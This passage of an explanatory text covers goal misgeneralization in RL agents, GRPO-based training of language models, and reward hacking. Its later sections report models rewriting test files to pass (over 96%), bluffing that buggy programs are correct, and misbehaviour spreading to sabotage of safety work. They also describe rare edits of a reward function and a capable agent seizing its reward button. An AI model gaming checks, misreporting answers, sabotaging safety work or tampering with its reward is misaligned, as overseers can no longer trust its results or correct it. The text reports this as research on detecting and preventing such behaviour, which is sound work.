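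The network's design, the learning algorithm and chance therefore determine what the agent learns. Researchers call the tendency of a network and algorithm to learn some solutions more readily than others an inductive bias. Moving right is an easy solution because it doesn't require the network to recognize a coin. It is a proxy, meaning a goal that agrees with the intended one in training but not everywhere. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal. For a language model, the grader's approval could be such a proxy, as the later case of o3 illustrates.

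The problem can arise even when the two reward functions differ at some steps. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version that only requires them to have the same best policies in every training situation. If the proxy's best policies do very badly by the intended goal in some new situation, training can produce a capable agent that pursues the proxy there.

Even when some training levels separate the goals, they may have little effect. Suppose 1% of levels have a moved coin, and an agent that always runs right touches half of these coins by accident. It then misses the coin in 0.5% of levels, which lowers its average reward by 0.05 out of a possible 10. Learning to avoid one more kind of monster could easily raise the average reward by more than that.

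*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which gave protection but no reward. Training episodes lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around, so preferring shields worked well enough. In test episodes of 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early, but this agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps learned to switch to apples once the monsters were gone.

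### Which goal the agent learns

Langosco and colleagues found several kinds of proxy in further experiments. In one experiment, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner.

In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it couldn't rely on position. It was then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding runs in which it got stuck or had to cross the line to reach the gem. This is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to find lines, since the training reward fits "find yellow things" equally well.

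In the third task, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it usually made sense to collect every key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to pick up all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which appeared in a corner of the screen.

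Two parts of one agent can also learn different proxies. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no noticeable difference. To test whether the actor was also aiming for the end wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. An actor aiming for the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but this one ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

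It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross, in mazes, and then tested which of two objects each agent would reach first. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. The two studies used different objects and training set-ups, so neither establishes a general rule.

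Most of Brown and Young's agents learned one goal and then a second. Preferences from the first stage often lasted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. Earlier preferences could also interfere with learning new ones. For example, an agent that learns to find red crosses and then red rings already heads for red things when the second stage begins, so it comes to value the ring shape much less than it would if the first goal had been a different colour. Reversing the order of two such goals could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

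### Inside the maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the cheese-seeking networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During this network's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right corner. The researchers tested it in about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to that corner separated at some point.

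The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In many of the others, it headed for the corner. Using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork where the routes separated, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The cheese's straight-line distance from the fork mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps between them. They concluded that the network has more than one goal and that seeing cheese nearby activates one of them.

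They then looked for the cheese goal in the network's activity. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a map of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of these channels, they saw activity that followed the cheese around the maze. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So these channels affect behaviour mainly by encoding where the cheese is.

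The researchers could also redirect the network by editing one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer. When they set a single number in one channel to a high value, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This changed the network's target, whereas such edits to the Sokoban network changed its route to a target.

This control was only partial. The network was harder to steer towards places far from its usual path to the top right corner. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better than changing one, but physically moving the cheese worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

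In another experiment, the researchers measured how the network's activity differed with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Similarly, they could strengthen the network's tendency to go to the corner but couldn't weaken it by reversing the edit.

### Is "goal" only a description?

The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* doesn't require the CoinRun agent to have a desire or an internal representation of a goal. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we explain a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had goals. The definition is therefore largely compatible with the sceptical view that the agent has no goal and that we are only describing its behaviour.

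But a description of the agent can still predict its behaviour correctly or incorrectly. When the wall was permeable, the actor behaved as "move right" predicted, not as "move to the wall" did.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to test whether it is useful to describe an agent as having goals. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some target with occasional random steps, and if it were a "device" that reacts to whatever is in front of it by a fixed rule. They tried this on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. A path to the goal's old position was about 8 million times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. For a path that mostly wandered at random, the second explanation fitted slightly better. The method is impractical for large environments because it has to consider every possible goal.

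Brown and Young tested predictions on a larger scale. They gave each object a score $s$ for each agent, and assumed that the probability of the agent choosing object A over object B was

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, for example, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. The 24 objects form 276 possible pairs. The researchers estimated the scores from three quarters of the data and used them to predict the rest. They correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of these pairs. Training hadn't required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects, so this result was far from guaranteed.

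Brown and Young also built a model that predicts preferences from an agent's training history. After they fitted it to agents trained on one goal, it predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. However, they tested only one type of network and one learning algorithm, in simple mazes, and trained each agent only once.

Researchers found numbers inside the maze-solving network that represent the cheese's position and influence the next move, so "goal" describes more than the network's behaviour. But someone who had watched the network only in mazes with nearby cheese would have called it a cheese-seeker, which shows the danger of naming a single goal too quickly.

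### Training on levels that separate the goals

The simplest remedy is to include training levels in which the proxy fails. A small share of these levels was enough in CoinRun, but other tasks need more. When Langosco and colleagues enlarged the area where the cheese could appear in the cheese-in-the-corner maze, agents still relied on its usual location until the area was quite large.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on three maze tasks and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and the wrong goal call for different behaviour. With ordinary training on random levels, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the tasks until this share reached about 10%. In the third task, 1% was enough for them to learn the intended goal.

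Designers also have to know what to vary in the training data, and few would have thought to include a pandemic before COVID-19. *Goal Misgeneralization* gives the example of an assistant trained before then to schedule someone's meetings with friends. If those meetings were always in restaurants, the assistant might keep booking tables during the pandemic, when the person would prefer a video call.

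### Asking which goal was meant

Another approach is to work out several goals that fit the training data and ask a person to choose. Armstrong and colleagues did this in CoinRun with a method they call concept extrapolation. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, recording images but receiving no rewards. An algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right end of the level and one for getting the coin.

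The agent could then show a person one image for each function and ask which was right, which took a single bit of human feedback. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen function, using its own estimate of the reward. A "prudent" version did not ask and instead maximized the average of the two functions.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the moved coin |
|---|---|
| Random movement to the right | 55.50% |
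| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent with one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

The agent with feedback also turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had kept jumping against the wall. But the evidence comes from only one game. The algorithm is proprietary, so others can't easily check the result, and some of the researchers worked for the company that developed it. The method also needs images from the new levels before the agent can adapt to them, and a person can choose the right goal only if the algorithm has proposed it.

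### Searching for levels where the agent does badly

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to find informative levels automatically. Their method uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent actually gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the level and $V$ the expected return. Suppose a simulated mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, with no discounting, and always goes to the corner. Its regret is 0 if the cheese is there and 1 if the cheese is somewhere it never passes. If only 1% of levels are of the second kind, its average regret is 0.01, which ordinary training might never correct. Its highest regret in any level, however, is 1.

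Minimax regret training tries to minimize this highest regret. An adversary, another part of the training program, picks levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this prevents goal misgeneralization if the optimization works well enough. Because the agent can observe which level it is in, some policy has zero regret in every level. If training gets within 0.05 of that ideal, the resulting policy can lose at most 0.05 in any level, so it can't ignore the cheese.

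In practice, the adversary stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and reuses them. A more advanced version also makes small changes to them. In the corner task, every version tested taught the agent to go to the cheese when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. The best version did well in all three tasks, even when only one in 100,000 original levels separated them.

That version calculated the best possible return exactly, which most designers cannot do. A more realistic estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved in the level. If the agent has never done well there, the estimated regret can be low even though its true regret is high. In the task with keys and chests, training with the more advanced adversary and this estimate worked less well than ordinary training on random levels.

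The method also fails if none of the original levels distinguishes between the goals and the adversary's changes can't create one that does. Even when the adversary finds such levels, the reward has to be correct in them, and a designer's reward function is most likely to be wrong in unusual cases.

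## Language models trained on answers that can be checked

The corridor agent had to find the reward by moving at random. A language model starts reinforcement learning in a much better position. Its developers first train it on a huge amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This pretrained model can continue a maths problem with something that looks like a solution, and some of these solutions are correct.

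Writing then becomes a reinforcement learning problem in which the state is the text so far and each action adds one token. A solution of 1,000 tokens is an episode of 1,000 actions, usually with a single reward at the end. An agent that picked tokens at random would almost never get that reward, so the method depends on pretraining to make useful behaviour fairly likely from the start.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, the reward comes from a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the correct one or by running tests on code. Developers don't have to learn a reward function from human choices, but they can use the method only where a program can judge the result.

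### From one score to a change in every token

Most RLVR projects use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It comes from DeepSeekMath, an earlier project of the Chinese company DeepSeek, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts. GRPO repeats four steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
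2. The checker scores each attempt.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.
4. It makes every token in an attempt more or less probable, in proportion to the result.

The quantity from step 3 is the attempt's advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

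GRPO is a policy-gradient method, like REINFORCE in the corridor, with the group's mean as the baseline. An older method, PPO, trains a separate critic to provide the baseline. According to Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, the critic is typically as large as the model, so leaving it out roughly halves the memory and computing power needed for training. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point.

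Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first is correct, so the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong attempt gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes every token of the correct attempt more probable, including those in any mistake the model later corrected. Training strengthened the corridor agent's mistaken step left in the same way, and in both cases it needs many attempts to distinguish the steps that helped.

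If all four attempts are correct, or all four are wrong, every score equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the group adds nothing to the update. Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero in this case. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that when scores are 0 or 1, the update points from the average wrong attempt towards the average correct one, and its size is multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores.

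| Correct attempts out of 4 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Multiplier of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 0 |

Groups with equal scores are common. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the probability that all eight attempts in a group fail is 0.95⁸, or 66%. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would have equal scores. A variant called DAPO discards such groups and samples more.

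Another variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Its multiplier is the square of the one in the table, so very easy and very hard problems count for less. On Big-Math, these problems make up 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. The division is useful if the developer wants the model to concentrate on them.

### DeepSeek-R1 and long reasoning

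*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed how much a single score per answer could change a large model. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without the usual step of first training on worked examples, and asked the model to write out its reasoning before its answer. The reward depended on the final answer and on following this format, but the reasoning could take any form.

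During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when it did this, which Guo and colleagues called an "aha moment".

The reward didn't depend on length or checking, but GRPO reinforces both if attempts that are longer or include checking succeed more often. Suppose two of eight attempts recheck a step and both are correct, while only one of the other six is. With three correct attempts out of eight, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The average advantage is 1.29 for the two attempts with a recheck and −0.43 for the other six. The words that begin a recheck therefore become more probable, and the responses get longer.

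Training could change features of the responses that the reward didn't depend on. The responses of this first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make the final DeepSeek-R1, the company added training on example conversations and on human preferences. R1 scored about the same as R1-Zero on AIME, at 79.8%, but the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of which responses users would prefer, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

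R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines or calculators. Guo and colleagues expected the next version to use them, because suitable training environments aren't hard to build.

### A small model that learns to search

A language model uses a tool by writing a request in an agreed format. When the model finishes a search query, the surrounding software pauses it, runs the search and adds the results to the text, and then the model continues writing. GRPO can treat the whole exchange as one attempt, as long as it trains the model only on the tokens it wrote and not on the search results.

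Jayadas and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B this way, a model with only 0.8 billion adjustable numbers. Each question required two to four linked facts. For example, to find out which river runs through a composer's birthplace, the model first has to search for the birthplace, because it needs that result to write the second query. The model searched a copy of Wikipedia and made five attempts at each question. An attempt ended when the model answered or reached the limit of 10 turns or 8,192 tokens.

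The researchers compared three rewards:

- Exact match gives 1 if the answer has the same words as a reference answer, and 0 otherwise.
- Word overlap gives partial credit. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "Marie Skłodowska Curie", two of its three words are right and none is missing, which earns 0.8.
- Word overlap with a floor gives 0.1 to an answer in the right format that would otherwise earn nothing.

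They trained three models with each reward and tested them on seven sets of questions, six of which were not used in training. Before training, the model's average exact-match rate was 0.092. The table shows each run's best result in the first 180 training steps.

| Reward in training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
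| Word overlap | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |

All nine runs improved greatly, and one trained on word overlap reached 0.352 after 310 steps. But the exact-match reward did worst in every run, even though the test measured exact matches.

Jayadas and colleagues suspect that groups with equal scores are the cause. If the five attempts at a question score 0.8, 0.4, 0, 0 and 0 for word overlap, their advantages are 1.75, 0.5, −0.75, −0.75 and −0.75, so the model learns to favour the nearly correct answer. With the exact-match reward, all five score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Early in training, fewer than 5% of attempts were exact matches. If that rate were the same for every question, over three quarters of groups would contain no match.

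The researchers didn't record the spread of scores within groups, so they couldn't test this explanation directly. The exact-match runs did have the smallest updates, as the explanation predicts. Larger groups might also have fixed the problem.

On the questions that needed several facts, the models trained on exact match ended 22.8% of attempts without an answer, compared with 12.7% for word overlap and 5.0% for overlap with the floor. They weren't worse at answering when they did finish, and they had the highest rate of exact matches among attempts that finished after two searches. The exact-match reward is the same for a wrong answer as for no answer, so finishing rarely increases the reward for a model that seldom finds the right one. With partial credit, finishing usually brings some reward.

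That also seems to have made the models more efficient. In the longest word-overlap run, the average number of searches and other tool calls fell from 6.6 to 3.4 per question, and the text became about 40% shorter. None of the rewards measured brevity, but an attempt that hit the token limit got no reward. The model came to work towards finishing in time because of what that led to, as the can-collecting robot did with docking. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since the researchers didn't vary the limit.

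The ranking of the rewards is less certain than the overall improvement. If the rewards made no difference, a reward chosen in advance would still have a 1 in 27 chance of coming last in all three runs. The researchers also picked the best checkpoints using the same questions they reported results on. When one exact-match run continued to 310 steps, it overtook the run with the floor, so exact match may just be slow to start. An earlier study of larger models found plain word overlap worse than exact match, because models trained with that reward stopped answering.

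### Does the training create abilities?

GRPO can only strengthen behaviour that the model has produced in some attempt. Researchers therefore disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Guo and colleagues leaned towards the second view when they wrote that pretrained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning.

One way to investigate is to give the original model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $\rho$, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is

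$$1 - (1-\rho)^K,$$

a measure that Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, call Pass@K. Suppose a model has a 2% chance on every problem in a test. Training raises this to 90% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the average rises from 2% to 45%. With 200 attempts, the original model solves about 98% of the problems and the trained one only 50%. Training has made the model far more useful in this example, but it has also narrowed the range of problems that the model can solve.

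In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported this kind of reversal in real models. That year, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that some Qwen models improved substantially at maths even when the rewards were random, while models from other families gained little or nothing. They attributed much of the gain to the Qwen models' existing habit of reasoning in code, which the training made more frequent. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued that training can add new abilities, because after much longer training their model solved some problems that the original had failed at every attempt.

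The two views are closer than they look. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the original model gets each one right half of the time. It completes the solution about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the solution about 60% of the time. The original model could already perform each step, but the ability to combine them is new for practical purposes. Training also changes which attempts the model makes next, so later updates can strengthen sequences that the original model would almost never have produced.

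The main lesson from the random rewards is that a higher test score alone doesn't show that the model learned from the content of the reward. Training with an uninformative reward must also fail to produce the same gain.

### When a bluff pays better than an honest attempt

A checker can often confirm one answer but not another. Suppose a model has to judge whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, a test can confirm this. But no set of tests can prove that a program is correct, so if the model is rewarded for answering "correct" whenever the tests find no fault, it will also be rewarded for calling programs with undetected bugs correct.

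Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a model learns to exploit this. On a buggy program, the answer "correct" is a bluff that always pays $b$. An honest attempt pays $r$, but only if the model finds a valid input, which happens with probability $p$. In a group that contains both kinds of answer, GRPO on average favours the one that pays more, so honesty should survive if

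$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1.$$

One of their models found valid inputs 73.5% of the time before this training. If a bluff pays 1, an honest attempt therefore has to pay more than 1/0.735 = 1.36. At 1.2, it is worth only 0.88 on average, and the model learns to bluff even though it usually could have found the bug. (Bottman and Oblomkov left out the division by the standard deviation, which would move the threshold.)

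They tested the rule on two code models, on maths problems where the model could answer "I don't know", and on logic puzzles. No run above the threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing. Some runs slightly below it also stayed honest, because practice raised $p$. In one logic task with a starting ratio of 0.95, the share of honest answers dropped sharply in all four runs, then recovered to 68–85%. Meanwhile, $p$ rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1.

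The researchers also replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the original success rate. The expected reward was the same at the start, but better attempts received no extra reward. All the lottery runs below the threshold ended in bluffing. Above it, the models stayed honest, but their success rate ended at 0.77, compared with 0.86 or 0.87 with the checker. In this task, unlike in the Qwen experiments, the model improved only when the reward was informative.

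Correct programs complicate the rule because learning to answer "correct" on them also makes the model more likely to give that answer on buggy programs. Runs only slightly above the threshold therefore moved towards bluffing at first. A much higher reward for finding bugs instead made the models worse at recognizing correct programs. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognized 45% and 52% of correct programs by the end of training, down from 80% and 74% before it.

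Bottman and Oblomkov also checked whether the bluffing models could still distinguish the two kinds of puzzle. Before training the models on the logic puzzles, they fitted a linear probe, like those used on the Sokoban network, to separate the two kinds. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the probe's scores still ranked the two kinds correctly 92% to 99% of the time, so the models retained the information even though they no longer answered according to it. The scores for the puzzles on which they bluffed had, however, shifted past the probe's original cutoff.

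These were small models, and the researchers deliberately rewarded bluffs that they could have detected. The rule is still useful because developers can use it to decide what to measure before training. It also suggests rewarding honest attempts generously at first, then reducing that reward once the model gets better at them.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

A model may also be able to change the checker. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) used an arithmetic task in which the model returns two files, a solution and a test. The test file is supposed to stay unchanged, but the reward comes from running whatever version the model returns. Models trained with ordinary RLVR learned to rewrite the test in over 96% of cases. The penalty for moving too far from the starting model didn't prevent this.

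Damani and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a second score, from a network that learned to distinguish the model's output from example solutions. Cheating fell to 1%, and the share of problems the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%. The examples came from another language model. The method worked even though a tenth of them contained the same cheat, but it could work only because most of them were free of it.

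In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on a task can change a model's behaviour well beyond that task. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, summarizes the experiment. The Anthropic researchers gave a model information about reward hacks, then trained it in environments where those hacks worked, and it reliably learned to use them. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that the training did not reward, including trying to sabotage safety work.

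One proposed explanation is that a pretrained model can imitate many kinds of character, and reinforcement learning selects among these as well as among particular skills. If cheating is typical of a character that deceives people and breaks rules, training that strengthens cheating may also strengthen that character's other traits.

If that is right, it should matter whether cheating breaks the rules. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the wider misbehaviour decreased when they told the model during training that the hack was permitted. This is a form of inoculation prompting, which Wichers and colleagues introduced in 2025. They instructed models to misbehave during training and found that the models misbehaved less later, without the instruction. A plausible reason is that a model that hacks with permission is following instructions, so training doesn't strengthen a tendency to break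 them. The technique can limit the damage from a faulty checker, but the checker still rewards the hack.

### Training on beneficial behaviour

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They had a language model generate conversations that call for qualities such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risks, and paired each conversation with criteria for a good response. In one example, a user asks whether a medical study the model cited really exists, and a good response retracts the claim. These conversations replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data. They trained a comparison model for equally long on ordinary data alone.

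The first model scored higher on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently by other researchers or teams, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and scores fell significantly on three evaluations. In a stricter test, all the added conversations were about health, and that model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding reward hacks on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

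The reward caused the improvement, not just the subject of the conversations. Rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations produced no significant gain on any of ten evaluations, while rewarding the original criteria produced significant gains on seven.

Some of the higher scores came from refusing more requests. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Among questions that neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

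A model might also behave well because it recognizes a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real users, which makes this less likely. The model improved on 14 of them, but by only 3.6 points on average, so the larger overall figure may overstate the benefit in ordinary use.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained models to give bad medical advice and measured how much this lowered their scores on three broader alignment evaluations. Scores fell by 0.07 to 0.16 for a model with the beneficial training and by 0.27 to 0.46 for a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The second model lacked ordinary reinforcement learning as well as the beneficial training, so the experiment can't show which part of the training protected the first model.

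## Whether OpenAI's o3 learned to pursue the grade itself

Some language models learned to bluff or to rewrite a test because doing so earned a higher reward, but we can't tell from this whether they were pursuing the reward itself. A model may have learned a trick that happens to score well, or it may work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever it is. The two kinds of model can behave identically throughout training and very differently afterwards.

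### A button on the office wall

Suppose a person trains the can-collecting robot by pressing a button on the wall whenever a can lands in the bin. Each press sends a reward of 1 to the learning algorithm. After long training, the robot can predict that pressing the button causes the reward. If it were alone and could reach the button, would it press it?

If the robot wants reward, it should press the button all night. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a robot trained with model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE probably wouldn't. While the robot was earning its rewards, its network was processing information about cans, bins and the routes between them, so training strengthened the parts of the network that find cans and carry them. The robot never pressed the button, so training never strengthened pressing it. Predicting that a press would cause a reward doesn't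 by itself give the robot a motive to press.

An untrained robot might press the button by accident, but this can be very unlikely. If the chance is one in a million per episode, the chance of even one press in 10,000 episodes is about 1%. Turner accepted that an early accidental press would make further presses more likely, and suggested keeping the button out of reach until the agent could predict the effects of pressing it.

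He also thought that a robot with enough foresight would avoid the button, because pressing it would strengthen the habit of pressing until the robot stopped collecting cans. If the robot's goal is to have a can in the bin, that outcome is bad by its own standard. Avoiding the button for this reason requires the ability to reason about one's own training, which is far beyond the robot arm or the CoinRun agent.

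One objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward, and so for agents that want it. Turner replied that training selects equally for agents that want anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only when a can lands in the bin, and the bin is the only red object in the office, then robots that want reward, cans in the bin or cans in something red all do equally well. He also pointed out that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people care more about other things.

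Another objection comes from proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy, which here would be to press the button. But the proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Turner remarked that if such proofs applied to people, anyone would end up crossing the world to take cocaine, because it is so rewarding. People who never try cocaine don't learn from its reward to seek it.

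### Agents that do aim at reward

Turner's argument doesn't cover every design. The planner in the corridor calculated the return of each possible plan from the rewards in its model. If we add the button to that model, pressing it has the highest return, so the planner presses it. Turner agrees that an agent like this aims at reward.

He and his critics disagree about programs such as AlphaZero, which combine search with learned values. One critic argued that a longer search reaches more real results of games and corrects more errors in the values, so the program's target is winning, the thing the reward measures. Turner answered that most lines of an actual search end at a learned estimate. The critic is describing where the program would end up with unlimited search, and Turner is describing what determines its next move. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* comes to a similar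 conclusion as Turner about agents that plan ahead: they are generally trying to do something, but it generally isn't to maximize the reward signal. ("Wireheading" is a common term for an agent stimulating its own reward.)

*Reward button alignment* predicts that an agent that plans with a learned model and learned values will want its reward button pressed. To instil this desire, someone presses the button a few times while the agent watches, and the agent receives the reward after each press. The press is easy to notice and always comes just before the reward, so credit assignment gives it a high value, and the agent then plans to bring about more presses. The essay compares this to a person becoming addicted after trying a drug. It predicts that the agent won't need millions of repetitions, since a person can plan to return to a restaurant after one delicious meal.

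For the recipe to work, the agent should already understand the world, and any other rewards should be weaker. The agent also has to experience the rewards, because telling it about the button isn't enough. Turner and *Reward button alignment* agree on this last point. Both expect an agent to value what it was dealing with when the reward came, which was cans in one example and a visible button press in the other.

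So it matters whether our robot could see the person at the wall. If it could, it saw both the can landing in the bin and the button press before every reward, and the rewards alone can't determine which of them it comes to value. CoinRun has the same ambiguity. *Reward button alignment* also considers hiding the button, so that the reward becomes associated with the rewarded act, such as sending a good email. It describes both versions as dangerous with a very capable agent, which would have a reason to seize control of a button it could see.

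A different reply concerns agents that keep learning while they act, and so must constantly choose between exploiting what they have learned and looking for something better. Suppose the corridor agent has found only the door, worth 0.3, and has 20 episodes left. If it uses one to explore, it gives up 0.3. If there is a 10% chance of finding the route to square 5, worth 0.729, the expected gain over the other 19 episodes is 0.1 × 19 × 0.429, or about 0.8, so exploring is worthwhile. To compare the two options, the agent needs a single quantity that measures both.

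That quantity is reward, or an estimate of it. On this view, Turner is right that reward usually isn't a target state, but reward does more than strengthen habits. It is a success metric, like the average pace on the runner's watch. An agent uses it to choose between target states while it is still learning, and stops doing so once its weights are frozen.

The third reply matters most for language models. An untrained robot has no concept of reward, so its early training can't strengthen thoughts about reward. A language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and tests before it receives any reward. It may write in its reasoning that the tests probably check only a few cases. If attempts with such remarks score better, GRPO makes the remarks more probable, just as it made DeepSeek's model recheck its work more often. Turner has since conceded that he overlooked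 this in 2022.

### Gaming a task and tampering with the reward

When language models began to cheat on coding tests, people asked Turner whether this refuted his 2022 argument. He answered that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. A model can find an unintended way to do well at a task, for example by writing the tests' expected outputs into its program. Or it can try to increase the reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that calculates it, which researchers call reward tampering. According to Turner, almost everything observed so far is the first kind, and his argument was about the second.

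The line between the two is blurry. The models that learned to rewrite their test file were changing part of the process that determined their reward. But they could have learned this as a fixed trick for one type of task, without learning to pursue reward more generally.

Turner's main evidence is a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model on a series of tasks it could exploit, first with easily discovered tricks such as flattering a user's political views, then with more sophisticated ones. When they gave the model a chance to edit its own reward function, it did so in only a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials. The low rate supports Turner's view that models don't readily tamper with their reward.

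Turner now thinks a model could come to pursue reward directly more easily than he believed in 2022, partly because pretraining text often describes clever AI systems as obsessed with reward, and a model might imitate that description. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce such a model by itself. He says that to prove him wrong, the model would have to choose more reward with the task undone over a completed task with no extra reward, and do so more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself.

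He doesn't accept a model's written reasoning as proof. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a pattern from its pretraining text. It may also be pursuing reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

### Why varied training might favour reasoning about reward

A model that can reason about reward may still do so only rarely. *Physics of RL*, an online essay from 2026, uses a simple mathematical model to work out when training would make such reasoning common. It divides a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If $p$ is the share of attempts with such reasoning, $S$ is their average reward and $L$ is the average reward of the others, the expected reward is

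$$R = p\,S + (1-p)\,L.$$

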